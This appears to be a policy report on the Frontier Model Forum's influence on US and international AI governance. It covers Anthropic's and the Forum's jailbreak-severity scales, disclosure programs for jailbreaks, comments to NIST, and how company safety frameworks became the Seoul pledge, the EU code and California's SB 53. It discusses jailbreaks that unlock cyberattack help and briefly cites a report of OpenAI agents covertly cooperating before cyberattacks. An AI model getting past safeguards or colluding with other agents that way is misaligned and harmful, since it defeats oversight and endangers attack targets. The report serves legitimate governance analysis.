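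The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day. In early July, Anthropic published a fuller account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks. It wanted developers and governments to discuss each jailbreak "in consistent terms". Until then, they had no agreed definitions, so a company could call a jailbreak minor while an agency called it a national security threat.

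The severity of a jailbreak depends largely on what it unlocks. Anthropic uses separate AI systems called classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests to Fable 5. It set them to block some harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A jailbreak that only gets one of those harmless requests through exposes a real gap but gains the user little, so it is far less serious than one that makes the model write ransomware.

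Anthropic modeled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to write the draft. Counting Anthropic, four of the Forum's six members were therefore working on it months before the Forum released its own scale.

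### How the draft scale works

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which it calls Informational, up to CJS-4, which it calls Critical. The three levels in between are low, medium and high, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What lowers the score | What raises it |
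|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools can already do the same thing | It gives expert-level help that could have severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on only one vulnerability | It works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How hard is it to turn the jailbreak into a working attack? | The attacker needs great skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
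| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the method? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The reviewer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. SecurityBrief UK reported that the highest totals count as Critical. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops and rates the jailbreak Informational.

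Reviewers can't lower the provisional level, but they can raise it if the total seems to understate the danger. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, or if it reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software.

An invented case shows how the scoring works. A researcher gets a model to find an unknown flaw in a popular program and turn it into a working attack. No other available tool could have found the flaw. The jailbreak works only for this one flaw, and it took the researcher months to discover, but anyone who knew the method could use it easily. The rating depends on what happens next:

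| | The researcher reports it privately | The researcher posts it online | Ordinary security tools learn to find the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest score | Highest score | Zero |
| Breadth | Zero | Zero | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponization | High | High | Not needed |
| Discoverability | Zero | Highest score | Not needed |
| Result | A moderate total, which the reviewer could raise because the program is popular | A higher total, which the reviewer could also raise | CJS-0 |

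The model does the same thing in all three situations. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner can already detect the flaw.

This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it tracks danger over time poorly because it brings back the "risk creep" the Forum had warned about in its work on thresholds. As ordinary AI models get better at hacking, a jailbreak with the same effects will receive a lower rating, even though attackers can do more harm overall.

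Anthropic also had an interest in how the scale turned out. After the government withdrew Anthropic's models over an apparently narrow jailbreak, the company proposed a scale on which narrow jailbreaks tend to score lower. Breadth matters because a method that works for many attacks can do more damage, and reviewers can still raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak. But an agency might reasonably give breadth less weight if a single successful attack could shut down a power grid.

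### The Forum's version

The Forum released its own rating framework in the autumn. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) described it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft: capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, since four Forum members had worked on the draft.

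Moving the scale to the Forum makes it easier for Anthropic's competitors to adopt. OpenAI might be more hesitant to grade its products on a scale that carries Anthropic's name than on one from the Forum, which OpenAI helps govern. The Forum's version, like Anthropic's draft, covers only cyber threats, so a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon still has no common rating.

No government agency appears to have announced that it will use either version. Anthropic received government feedback on its draft, so some officials know the approach. Undisclosed use would be hard to detect because the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. The Commerce Department could be using a similar scale, a different one or none.

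Some people want the government to write the scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, calls for NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies to set hazard levels for AI, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities. These levels would apply to whole models and come with required safeguards. The two kinds of scale differ mainly in who decides what counts as dangerous, but they could work together, since a jailbreak matters more in a more dangerous model.

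### Who does the grading

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, complained in August 2026 that developers grade jailbreaks in their own products. The two wrote that the companies often use rubrics that outsiders can't see, and that a finding one developer treats as extremely serious might hardly interest another. Developers also have a reason to give low grades, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Even FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, finds that they dispute its severity ratings and set their own deadlines for fixes.

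Gleave's organization had received a grant from the Forum's AI Safety Fund nine months earlier. That is modest evidence that grantees feel free to criticize the companies behind the Fund.

Reporting a jailbreak can be difficult. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered researchers a specific way to do it. For CBRN jailbreaks, both required a non-disclosure agreement that could keep a researcher silent even after the company had fixed the problem. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

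A researcher who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic under a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to warn OpenAI, even if the jailbreak works on both companies' models. Anthropic could pass on the warning through the Forum's channel. But it doesn't have to, the researcher may never find out whether it did, and the warning would not reach xAI or any other developer outside the Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and publish how much they use it.

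Google says it doesn't run a disclosure program for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and because it prefers the feedback tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also tried the tools and found no way to describe a method or to learn whether anyone had acted on a report. The underlying weakness may take years to fix, as Google argues, but that doesn't explain why Google can't accept detailed reports in the meantime.

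Anthropic has gone further, at least for cyberattacks. After the withdrawal, it opened a program that lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies and can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay them, and its program for CBRN jailbreaks remains much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference better than the level of risk does.

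They welcomed Anthropic's draft scale, and a public rubric addresses part of their complaint because a researcher can now score a finding and challenge a company that rates it much lower. However, Anthropic did not assign the scoring to anyone independent, so the developer that receives a report would normally grade it. The rule against lowering the final level offers limited protection, because a company that wanted a low rating could give low scores on the four axes.

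Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade jailbreak reports and publish statistics on how quickly companies fix their models. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports of flaws and arranging fixes with the companies affected. An AI version would need expert staff, strong security and cooperation from developers, none of which is guaranteed. Its large collection of working jailbreaks would also make it an attractive target for thieves. But it would notify affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, so officials would no longer have to rely on a company's account of how serious a jailbreak was.

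## What the Forum told US agencies and what they did with it

The government gets no warnings through the Forum's private channel, but the Forum does advise it. The Forum sent federal bodies five formal comments between September 2024 and March 2026, and its director testified before Congress in June 2026. It is much easier to find out what the Forum told officials than whether they used any of it.

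### Four kinds of evidence

Uptake means that Forum wording, categories or methods appear in a government document. The evidence for it can take four forms, from strongest to weakest:

1. The agency cites the Forum.
2. The agency publishes a draft, the Forum asks for a change, and the agency makes that change in the next draft.
3. The agency uses an unusual phrase of the Forum's, or the same list in the same order, without naming the Forum.
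4. The agency and the Forum recommend similar things in different words.

None of these proves influence. Officials may cite a document that only confirms what they had already decided, and they may change a draft because 20 other people asked for the same thing. The evidence is weaker the more likely the agency was to write the same words anyway.

Finding a phrase from the Forum's comment in an agency's next draft is stronger evidence of influence if the agency was unlikely to add it without being persuaded. As a rough illustration, suppose we start with a 50% chance that the comment persuaded the agency to add the phrase. If the agency had an 80% chance of adding it anyway, finding it in the draft raises our estimate only to 56%, since 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56. If the phrase was so unusual that the agency had only a 5% chance of adding it anyway, the estimate rises to 95%.

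Similarities between Forum and agency documents are weak evidence of influence, because people in AI safety read the same papers and move between the same employers. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI, part of NIST) in April 2024, had earlier led a research team at OpenAI. That July, the institute published the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which cited the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. Four months later, the Forum used the same four companies as its examples in *Components of Safety Frameworks*. Any similarity between the two documents could easily come from those four policies.

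Ideas also pass from government to industry. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI described dangerous models partly as ones that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. The Forum's May 2025 biosafety threshold also concerns models that help people with limited expertise. Someone who found that idea in a later government document might credit it to the Forum, although the White House had published it first.

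### The formal channels

The Forum's list of publications gives the dates of its formal contacts with the US government:

| Date | What the Forum did | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2024 | Joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium as a founding member | The institute's work on guidelines and testing |
| 9 September 2024 | Commented on a NIST draft | Managing the misuse of AI models (NIST AI 800-1) |
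| 3 December 2024 | Answered a request from the institute | AI models for chemistry and biology |
| 14 March 2025 | Answered a White House request | The AI Action Plan |
| 12 September 2025 | Commented on a NIST outline | A standard for testing AI |
| 9 March 2026 | Answered a request from CAISI | The security of AI agents |
| 4 June 2026 | Testified before a House subcommittee | AI and cybersecurity |

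The consortium had more than 200 founding members, including the Forum and, separately, its member companies. Critics of industry could also join. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, described itself as an active member (CDT, 2025). The consortium gave the Forum and many other organizations the same regular access to the institute's staff.

Anyone could also answer the five requests for comment, so the Forum did not need a special relationship with the government to use these channels. Officials who received its comments had no duty to act on them.

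### The Forum's comment on misuse

NIST AI 800-1 is the best test case because NIST published one draft before the Forum's comment and another after it. The document contains voluntary guidelines for preventing the deliberate misuse of powerful AI models, for example to build a weapon or break into computers. NIST released the first draft in July 2024 and the second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025.

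The Forum's five-page comment is mostly friendly. The Forum praised NIST for stressing security and for admitting that misuse is hard to measure. It made four main requests. In a footnote, it also asked NIST to stay consistent with its own AI Risk Management Framework and with a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department.

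| The Forum's request | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft | Did NIST do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say explicitly whether developers should assess "marginal risk" | Asks developers to compare a model with other tools, without using the term | Uses the term in the scope and in the advice on risk assessment | Yes |
| Explain which outside experts count | Refers to "relevant expertise" | Lists several kinds of expert in an appendix on chemistry and biology | Partly |
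| Warn more clearly that publishing details of tests can be dangerous | Already limits disclosure that would endanger the public | Adds advice on what to publish and what to restrict | Mostly |
| Distinguish AI models from the systems built on them | Mentions both without explaining the difference | Recommends testing both, but the glossary doesn't separate them | Partly |

**Marginal risk** is the extra danger a model adds to what people could already do. If a search engine gives the same dangerous instructions as a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk may be small. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency's summary of its revisions, lists marginal risk as one of the five main updates. This update is also the Forum's best claim to have changed a government document.

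The Forum did not coin the term "marginal risk," however, which weakens the claim. In its comment, the Forum quoted a definition from the NTIA report, and NIST cited the same report when it added the term. NIST also cited a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the risks of open models, which it had already used in the July draft, so it had a source for the idea before the Forum commented. By then, marginal risk was also a central issue in the argument over whether companies should release their models for anyone to download. The Forum's question may have encouraged NIST to use the term, but NIST could well have used it anyway.

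The wording NIST chose also allows "risk creep", because under it developers are supposed to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. The Forum warned about this problem only in June 2025, nine months after it endorsed NIST's approach.

The Forum wanted NIST to clarify whether the outside experts it had in mind were scientists in particular, and suggested microbiologists, virologists and other people with doctorates and laboratory experience. NIST's appendix mentions virologists and molecular biologists, but also recommends expertise in biodefense, law enforcement and national security. This broader range is probably better, since a virologist may know how to grow a virus but not much about how terrorists behave.

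NIST also made a change here that the Forum had not requested. In July, it advised developers to consider consulting *external* experts to find gaps in their lists of threats. In January, it was more specific about what experts should know but referred only to "expert opinions", so a developer could rely on its own staff.

The Forum's request on publishing test details was the most substantial of the four. It argued that publishing too much about a test could help attackers, and that the questions could end up in the training data of later models, making the test useless. As a compromise, it suggested that companies publish some of their prompts and withhold the rest. But NIST's July draft already partly reflected this idea, since it asked for only "a representative subset" of the test data.

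In January, NIST kept its advice that companies describe each test in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, but added that they might need to limit sensitive details to national security authorities. In the chemistry and biology appendix, it listed items that could be useful to publish, such as the general method and broad categories of attacker. It suggested more caution with detailed threat scenarios and newly discovered routes to a weapon. This went further than the Forum's comment.

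Two months later, the Forum published its own reporting tiers for biological tests, which draw a similar line between public and restricted information. NIST published its list first. The Forum's experts may have discussed the idea with NIST staff before then, but there is no public record of that.

The distinction between **models and systems** matters because the same model can refuse a dangerous request in one product and answer it in another, depending on the safeguards around it. In January, NIST recommended testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. This is close to what the Forum wanted, except that NIST did not include the definition.

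Another likely reason for this change is that NIST had begun advising companies that build products on someone else's model, which required it to say more about products. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM launched in 2023 to promote open AI, had asked NIST to cover the many companies that handle a model after its developer releases it. NIST added a section on them, including cloud providers, app developers and app stores.

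### Who else can claim the changes

NIST said more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had commented, but it did not credit any of them individually. Several have claimed some of the credit. The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback, such as more detail on timing.

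Other groups could make similar claims. The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, asked NIST to arrange its objectives by stage of a model's life, and NIST added a diagram that does this. SIIA, a software trade association, asked NIST to recognize the limits of current measurement and to label some practices "aspirational". NIST added a footnote saying that developers may not be able to fully achieve some objectives with current science.

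In its July draft, NIST asked each company to decide how much risk of misuse was unacceptable and to set a risk threshold for each threat it identified. GovAI, a research organization, objected to basing release decisions on a comparison of risk estimates with such thresholds, and suggested a broader approach that could include capability thresholds. In January, NIST dropped the risk thresholds and told companies to match their safeguards to the capabilities they expected a model to have.

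The Forum took a similar position in its brief on thresholds a month later, but its comment to NIST doesn't mention thresholds. If GovAI had not published its comment, the change would look like good evidence of the Forum's influence.

NIST also softened several passages in ways that suit developers:

- In July, it said a company might need to modify, delay or cancel a release. In January, it mentioned only modifying or delaying one.
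- It had suggested that a company might decide not to develop a very dangerous model at all. It now suggests delaying development if necessary.
- It had recommended using independent outside experts to attack a model's safeguards. Independence is now one of several factors to consider.
- It had wanted companies to report on their risk management to independent people who could publicly disclose any failings. It removed this recommendation.

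The Forum's comment asked for none of these changes. Individual members or other companies may have requested them, or NIST staff may have decided that the July draft was unrealistic. The changes support the suspicion that industry weakened the guidelines more than the Forum's own requests do, but they are not evidence that the Forum was responsible.

NIST did not cite the Forum in any of the January draft's 111 endnotes, although the AI Alliance had urged it to build on the Forum's best practices for safety evaluations. It did cite industry material from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. NIST apparently preferred to go directly to the companies and the research papers.

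One change closely matches what the Forum requested and three partly match, with no citation for any of them. The Forum's comment was probably one of several reasons for the marginal risk wording. The other changes have too many plausible explanations to give the Forum much credit.

The changes have also had limited effect, because NIST does not appear to have finished the document. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still calls the guidelines a draft. NIST accepted comments on the January draft until 15 March 2025. CDT, which had also read the first version, called the new one a "marked improvement". The Forum's publications list shows no comment on the new draft, but the day before NIST's deadline the Forum sent the White House its ideas for the AI Action Plan. The Forum's small staff may have had to choose between the two,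 and the new administration's plan was probably a better use of their time than a draft left over from the old one.

### The other four comments

There is even less evidence that agencies used the Forum's other comments. In October 2024, NIST (2024) asked for advice on AI models built specifically for chemistry and biology, such as programs that design proteins. It wanted practical examples and recommendations that would help it assess the risks without holding back research. The Forum responded to the question of how to assess these models' dual-use capabilities in *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024).

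Six weeks later, NIST published its second draft on misuse, which left out specialized chemistry and biology models. NIST said these models needed additional consideration and cited its own request for advice, but none of the replies. It does not appear to have published guidance on them since.

The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan. In the final plan of July 2025, it told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and proposed a center where companies and agencies could share information about AI security threats. Both ideas fit well with the Forum's work, and the Forum's members had signed their own information-sharing agreement in March. This resemblance does not show that the Forum influenced the plan, which does not appear to credit it. Many companies, think tanks and officials wanted the government to test frontier models, and other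 industries had been running information-sharing centers for decades.

The Forum's route to influencing NIST's testing standard was less direct. NIST was preparing an early draft to hand over to private standards bodies, which would then write the actual standard. If the Forum's September 2025 comment changed NIST's draft, the effect might appear years later in the final standard. No effect is visible yet.

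CAISI's request on AI agents is the most recent of the five. The Forum replied in March 2026 and published its own brief on agent security in June. CAISI does not appear to have cited either document. Agencies often take more than a year to turn comments into guidance, so it is too early to call this a failure.

### What the Forum asked Congress for

The House hearing in June 2026 gave the Forum a more public audience. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists four witnesses: Sandra Joyce of Google, a Forum member; Meserole for the Forum; Jack Cable of the security start-up Corridor; and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

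Meserole asked policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels and to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

The export control request matters although the Forum's members are all American, because US law can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen as an export, even if that person works in California. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a company that wanted to warn a rival about a dangerous capability might have to check whether the information was controlled and who would read it. Lawyers can answer these questions, but slowly, and a warning about a cyberattack may be useless after a few days.

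Clearer rules would help with this and would have little downside for the public. But the requests were modest for an organization that had been studying severe risks for three years. Both would make it easier for companies to do what they already wanted to do, without requiring them to test a model, report an accident or let an outsider check their work.

The subcommittee showed little sign of focusing on these points. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) summarizes the hearing under a headline about America's lead in developing and deploying frontier models. Congress does not appear to have given the Forum the legal clarity it wanted. Eight days after the hearing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a Forum member, to withdraw two models. This was a much bigger problem than the lack of clarity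 the Forum had raised about the same body of law.

Outsiders may now be unable to trace the government's most important decisions about frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) examines a June 2026 executive order that directs national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government can ask its developer for access up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. The order doesn't publicly define "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it.

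The federation wants independent research centers to check the standard, because a single agency that both writes and applies it could miss its own mistakes. Secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether the agencies used the Forum's work. They might have copied its cyber thresholds word for word or never opened its reports. Since the agencies are measuring the members' models, they may well have talked to the companies directly and not needed the Forum.

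### From safety to national security

The Forum's language changed less than one might expect after President Trump succeeded President Biden in January 2025. Its September 2024 comment referred repeatedly to "AI safety", never used the phrase "national security", and described the dangers as threats to public safety and critical infrastructure. In June 2026, Meserole opened his testimony with the resilience of US cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

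The government had started to change its own language before Trump took office. In July 2024, NIST described its subject as the risk that people would misuse models to cause harm. In a new draft in January 2025, five days before the inauguration, it specified harm "to public safety or national security". It also removed a sentence that named bias, discrimination and hallucination as important risks outside the document's scope. The new draft cited the national security memorandum on AI that Biden had issued the previous October.

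The new administration went further, revoking Biden's executive order on AI on its first day and removing "Safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute in early June 2025. The Forum dropped the same word from "frontier AI safety frameworks" at about the same time, though it had begun that change in April, before the institute was renamed. It could have been following the political mood, its members' usage, or both.

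Some of the later titles also provide little evidence of the Forum's preferences. The Forum wrote about "safety considerations" for biological models in 2024 and "security considerations" for agents in 2026 because the agencies had chosen those subjects.

The Forum's subjects hardly changed after the election. It continued to work on the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and model theft. It kept the name of the AI Safety Fund and still describes its work as safety and security, which it had already called "inextricably linked" in the 2024 comment.

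The Forum's narrow focus made it easy for the group to keep officials interested across administrations without changing its work. A model that helps a terrorist make a virus is a safety problem to one administration and a national security problem to the next, but the same test can measure it for both. An organization that had spent those years on biased hiring software would have had a much harder time.

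## How company frameworks became summit pledges and law

Lawmakers have taken up the frontier AI framework more than anything else the Forum works on. At the start of September 2023, no AI company had published one. Since January 2026, California law has required every large developer of frontier models to publish one and comply with it.

One explanation is that companies wrote the rules they wanted and states adopted them. Another is that states asked companies for the frameworks, then made them binding. In the Forum's *Annual Report*, Meserole wrote that the Forum had played "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks, but the dates make that hard to accept.

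### The first policies

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from METR, a testing non-profit that was then a team called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the team's thinking a week later.

Its bioweapons example shows how such a policy works. A company decides in advance that its current safeguards would be inadequate for a model that can guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. It states what it would need first, such as security that prevents theft of the model and controls that reliably stop users from getting help with a weapon. It then tests its models for early signs of the ability. If the ability appears before the safeguards are ready, the company holds back the model, and if its security is too weak,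 it also stops developing more models with that ability. Outsiders need some way to check that the company follows its policy.

METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry, because a company has to stop only if it finds a danger in testing. Both groups could support the same document without settling their disagreement, as people do with a boundary object.

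METR saw these policies as practice for future rules and did not want them to replace regulation. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and in October 2023 it edited the page to make this clearer after some readers worried that it was offering a substitute. It predicted that outsiders would probably demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves. It also thought a careful company might sometimes have to continue because reckless rivals were racing ahead. In that case, METR thought the company should openly tell its employees, board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

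One of the Forum's founding members pioneered the framework, with help from a non-profit, when the Forum was two months old and had no executive director.

### The request before Bletchley

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. They did so on 27 October. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six now make up the Forum, though Amazon and Meta joined later. A UK Government list published the same day adds a seventh, the start-up Inflection.

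The government had asked about nine areas, including model testing, security and labels for AI-generated material. The first was "responsible capability scaling", which was METR's idea under a slightly different name.

The UK Government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggested that companies define thresholds precisely enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested that companies prepare to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the agreed safeguards were in place, and that they share details of their risk assessments with governments.

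The officials thanked the Alignment Research Center (then METR's parent organization), GovAI, the RAND Corporation and several others, but not the Forum. They showed the document to the companies before publishing it, called it a "potential menu", and stressed that it was not government policy.

### The Seoul pledge

On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is in AGORA, a database of AI policies, and has eight numbered paragraphs on what the companies should do.

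In the strongest promise, companies agreed to state the thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead.

The pledge greatly increased the number of frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released detailed policies before the pledge, so the Bletchley request had produced few such policies. By April 2025, ten of the 16 original signatories were on the Forum's list of companies with published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that IBM and Samsung, two more of the 16, had published something similar.

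Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which make up half of the Forum's membership, were among the companies that published frameworks only after the pledge. The pledge explains why they published, and why Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI, which don't belong to the Forum, also did so after signing. The Forum's requirement that members publish guidelines on evaluating and reducing risks could explain only the first three.

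The companies had some influence over what they promised. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine bills, codes and pledges. It counted the Seoul text among the two lightest and thought the text probably reflected weeks of negotiation with companies. The Seoul text uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times and requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models.

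### The Forum's reports and the Paris event

The Forum published its guide to the contents of a framework in November 2024. The guide helped companies carry out a pledge that governments had obtained from them in Seoul six months earlier.

During the Paris summit in February 2025, the Forum hosted a side event on harmonizing frameworks. The ten panelists included Chris Painter, who had helped METR frame and word its original proposal. Technical reports on capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments followed over the next few months.

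When the Forum introduced the series in April, it said that companies increasingly agreed on the overall structure of a framework but still implemented it in significantly different ways. More consistent methods would let outsiders compare one company's assurances with another's. This was useful work for the Forum because METR could compare what companies had published, but the Forum could also ask its members what they actually did.

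In its first report, the Forum also closely followed the wording of the Seoul pledge, describing capability thresholds in terms of "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards.

Meserole's claim about pioneering is more convincing if it refers to these reports. The Forum did early work on how to implement frameworks, but three of its founding members had published their own frameworks before the Forum wrote a guide to them.

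### Europe's version

The EU's AI Act broadly requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, but leaves the details to a code of practice. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the chairs Marietje Schaake, Matthias Samwald and the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio drafted the code's Safety and Security chapter with six vice chairs. None of the three chairs works for a frontier developer. They revised the text after several rounds of comments, including from companies.

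The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) was completed on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI company staff, explains that a company that refuses to sign must show compliance in some other way. Meta, a Forum member, refused to sign. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed the safety chapter, as did xAI, which is not a member. The Forum's members had no common position on whether to accept the code.

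The largest change was in outside testing. Signatories must normally test each new model themselves and have independent external evaluators test it too. Evaluators should get enough information and computing power, and the code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. They may also need a version with few guardrails, if the developer can provide one securely. A company can skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

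Companies objected that the requirement went beyond the AI Act, according to CSIS, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The drafters kept a reduced version of it.

METR then helped companies turn the rules back into a framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written as if by an imaginary developer. It marks which passages come from the EU code, which from California law and which from neither, and anyone can copy it for free.

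### California and New York

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a report on what to do instead. After the report appeared in June 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, changed his new bill, SB 53, to "more closely align" with its recommendations, as Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* recounts. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

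The companies did not all support the bill. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and the California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. Three other trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

Still, the law builds on what companies were already doing. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature finds that major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

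New York's RAISE Act was originally a different kind of law from California's SB 53. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and a March 2026 amendment brought it closely into line with SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as Kodama and Chen note, requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does.

### Four texts side by side

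The table compares the Seoul pledge with the Forum's April 2025 summary of a framework, the EU code and SB 53.

| Element | Seoul, May 2024 | The Forum, April 2025 | EU code, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | Change since Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | "Assess the risks posed by their frontier models" throughout development and use | "Forward-looking processes for identifying high-severity risks", including CBRN and cyber | CBRN, cyber offense, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus other serious risks the developer identifies | CBRN, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI systems, and AI systems evading control | Hardened, because both laws name risks that developers must cover |
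| Thresholds | Points at which risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards | "Processes for setting capability thresholds" that trigger safeguards or limits on development | Risk tiers, including at least one beyond the model's current abilities | "Defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Kept, though California dropped the idea of an intolerable risk |
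| Safeguards | Keep risks below the thresholds, or do not develop or deploy the model | "Defense-in-depth strategies to prevent misuse", with checks on whether they work | Go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Describe the approach to "applying mitigations" and to reviewing them before release | Hardened in the EU; California dropped the promise to stop |
| Outside assessment | Consider outside results "as appropriate" | Governance "including third-party assessments" | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Describe the approach to "using third parties" and disclose how far they took part | Hardened in the EU; California requires only disclosure |

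All four elements survived, but the obligations changed. The companies that signed in Seoul made a serious promise that nobody could enforce. California can enforce a company's framework but does not tell the company how much to promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does not require a developer to reduce a risk it has found. The group also expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

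A company that makes a stricter promise in its framework takes on more legal risk. Suppose two companies each build a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. One promised in its published framework to withhold such a model until its safeguards work, while the other promised only to "consider appropriate measures". If both release their models without effective safeguards, the first has broken its framework and could face a fine, but the second may have complied.

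The first company could also weaken its framework before the release. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no minimum standard that the new version must meet. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could not pretend that the danger had gone.

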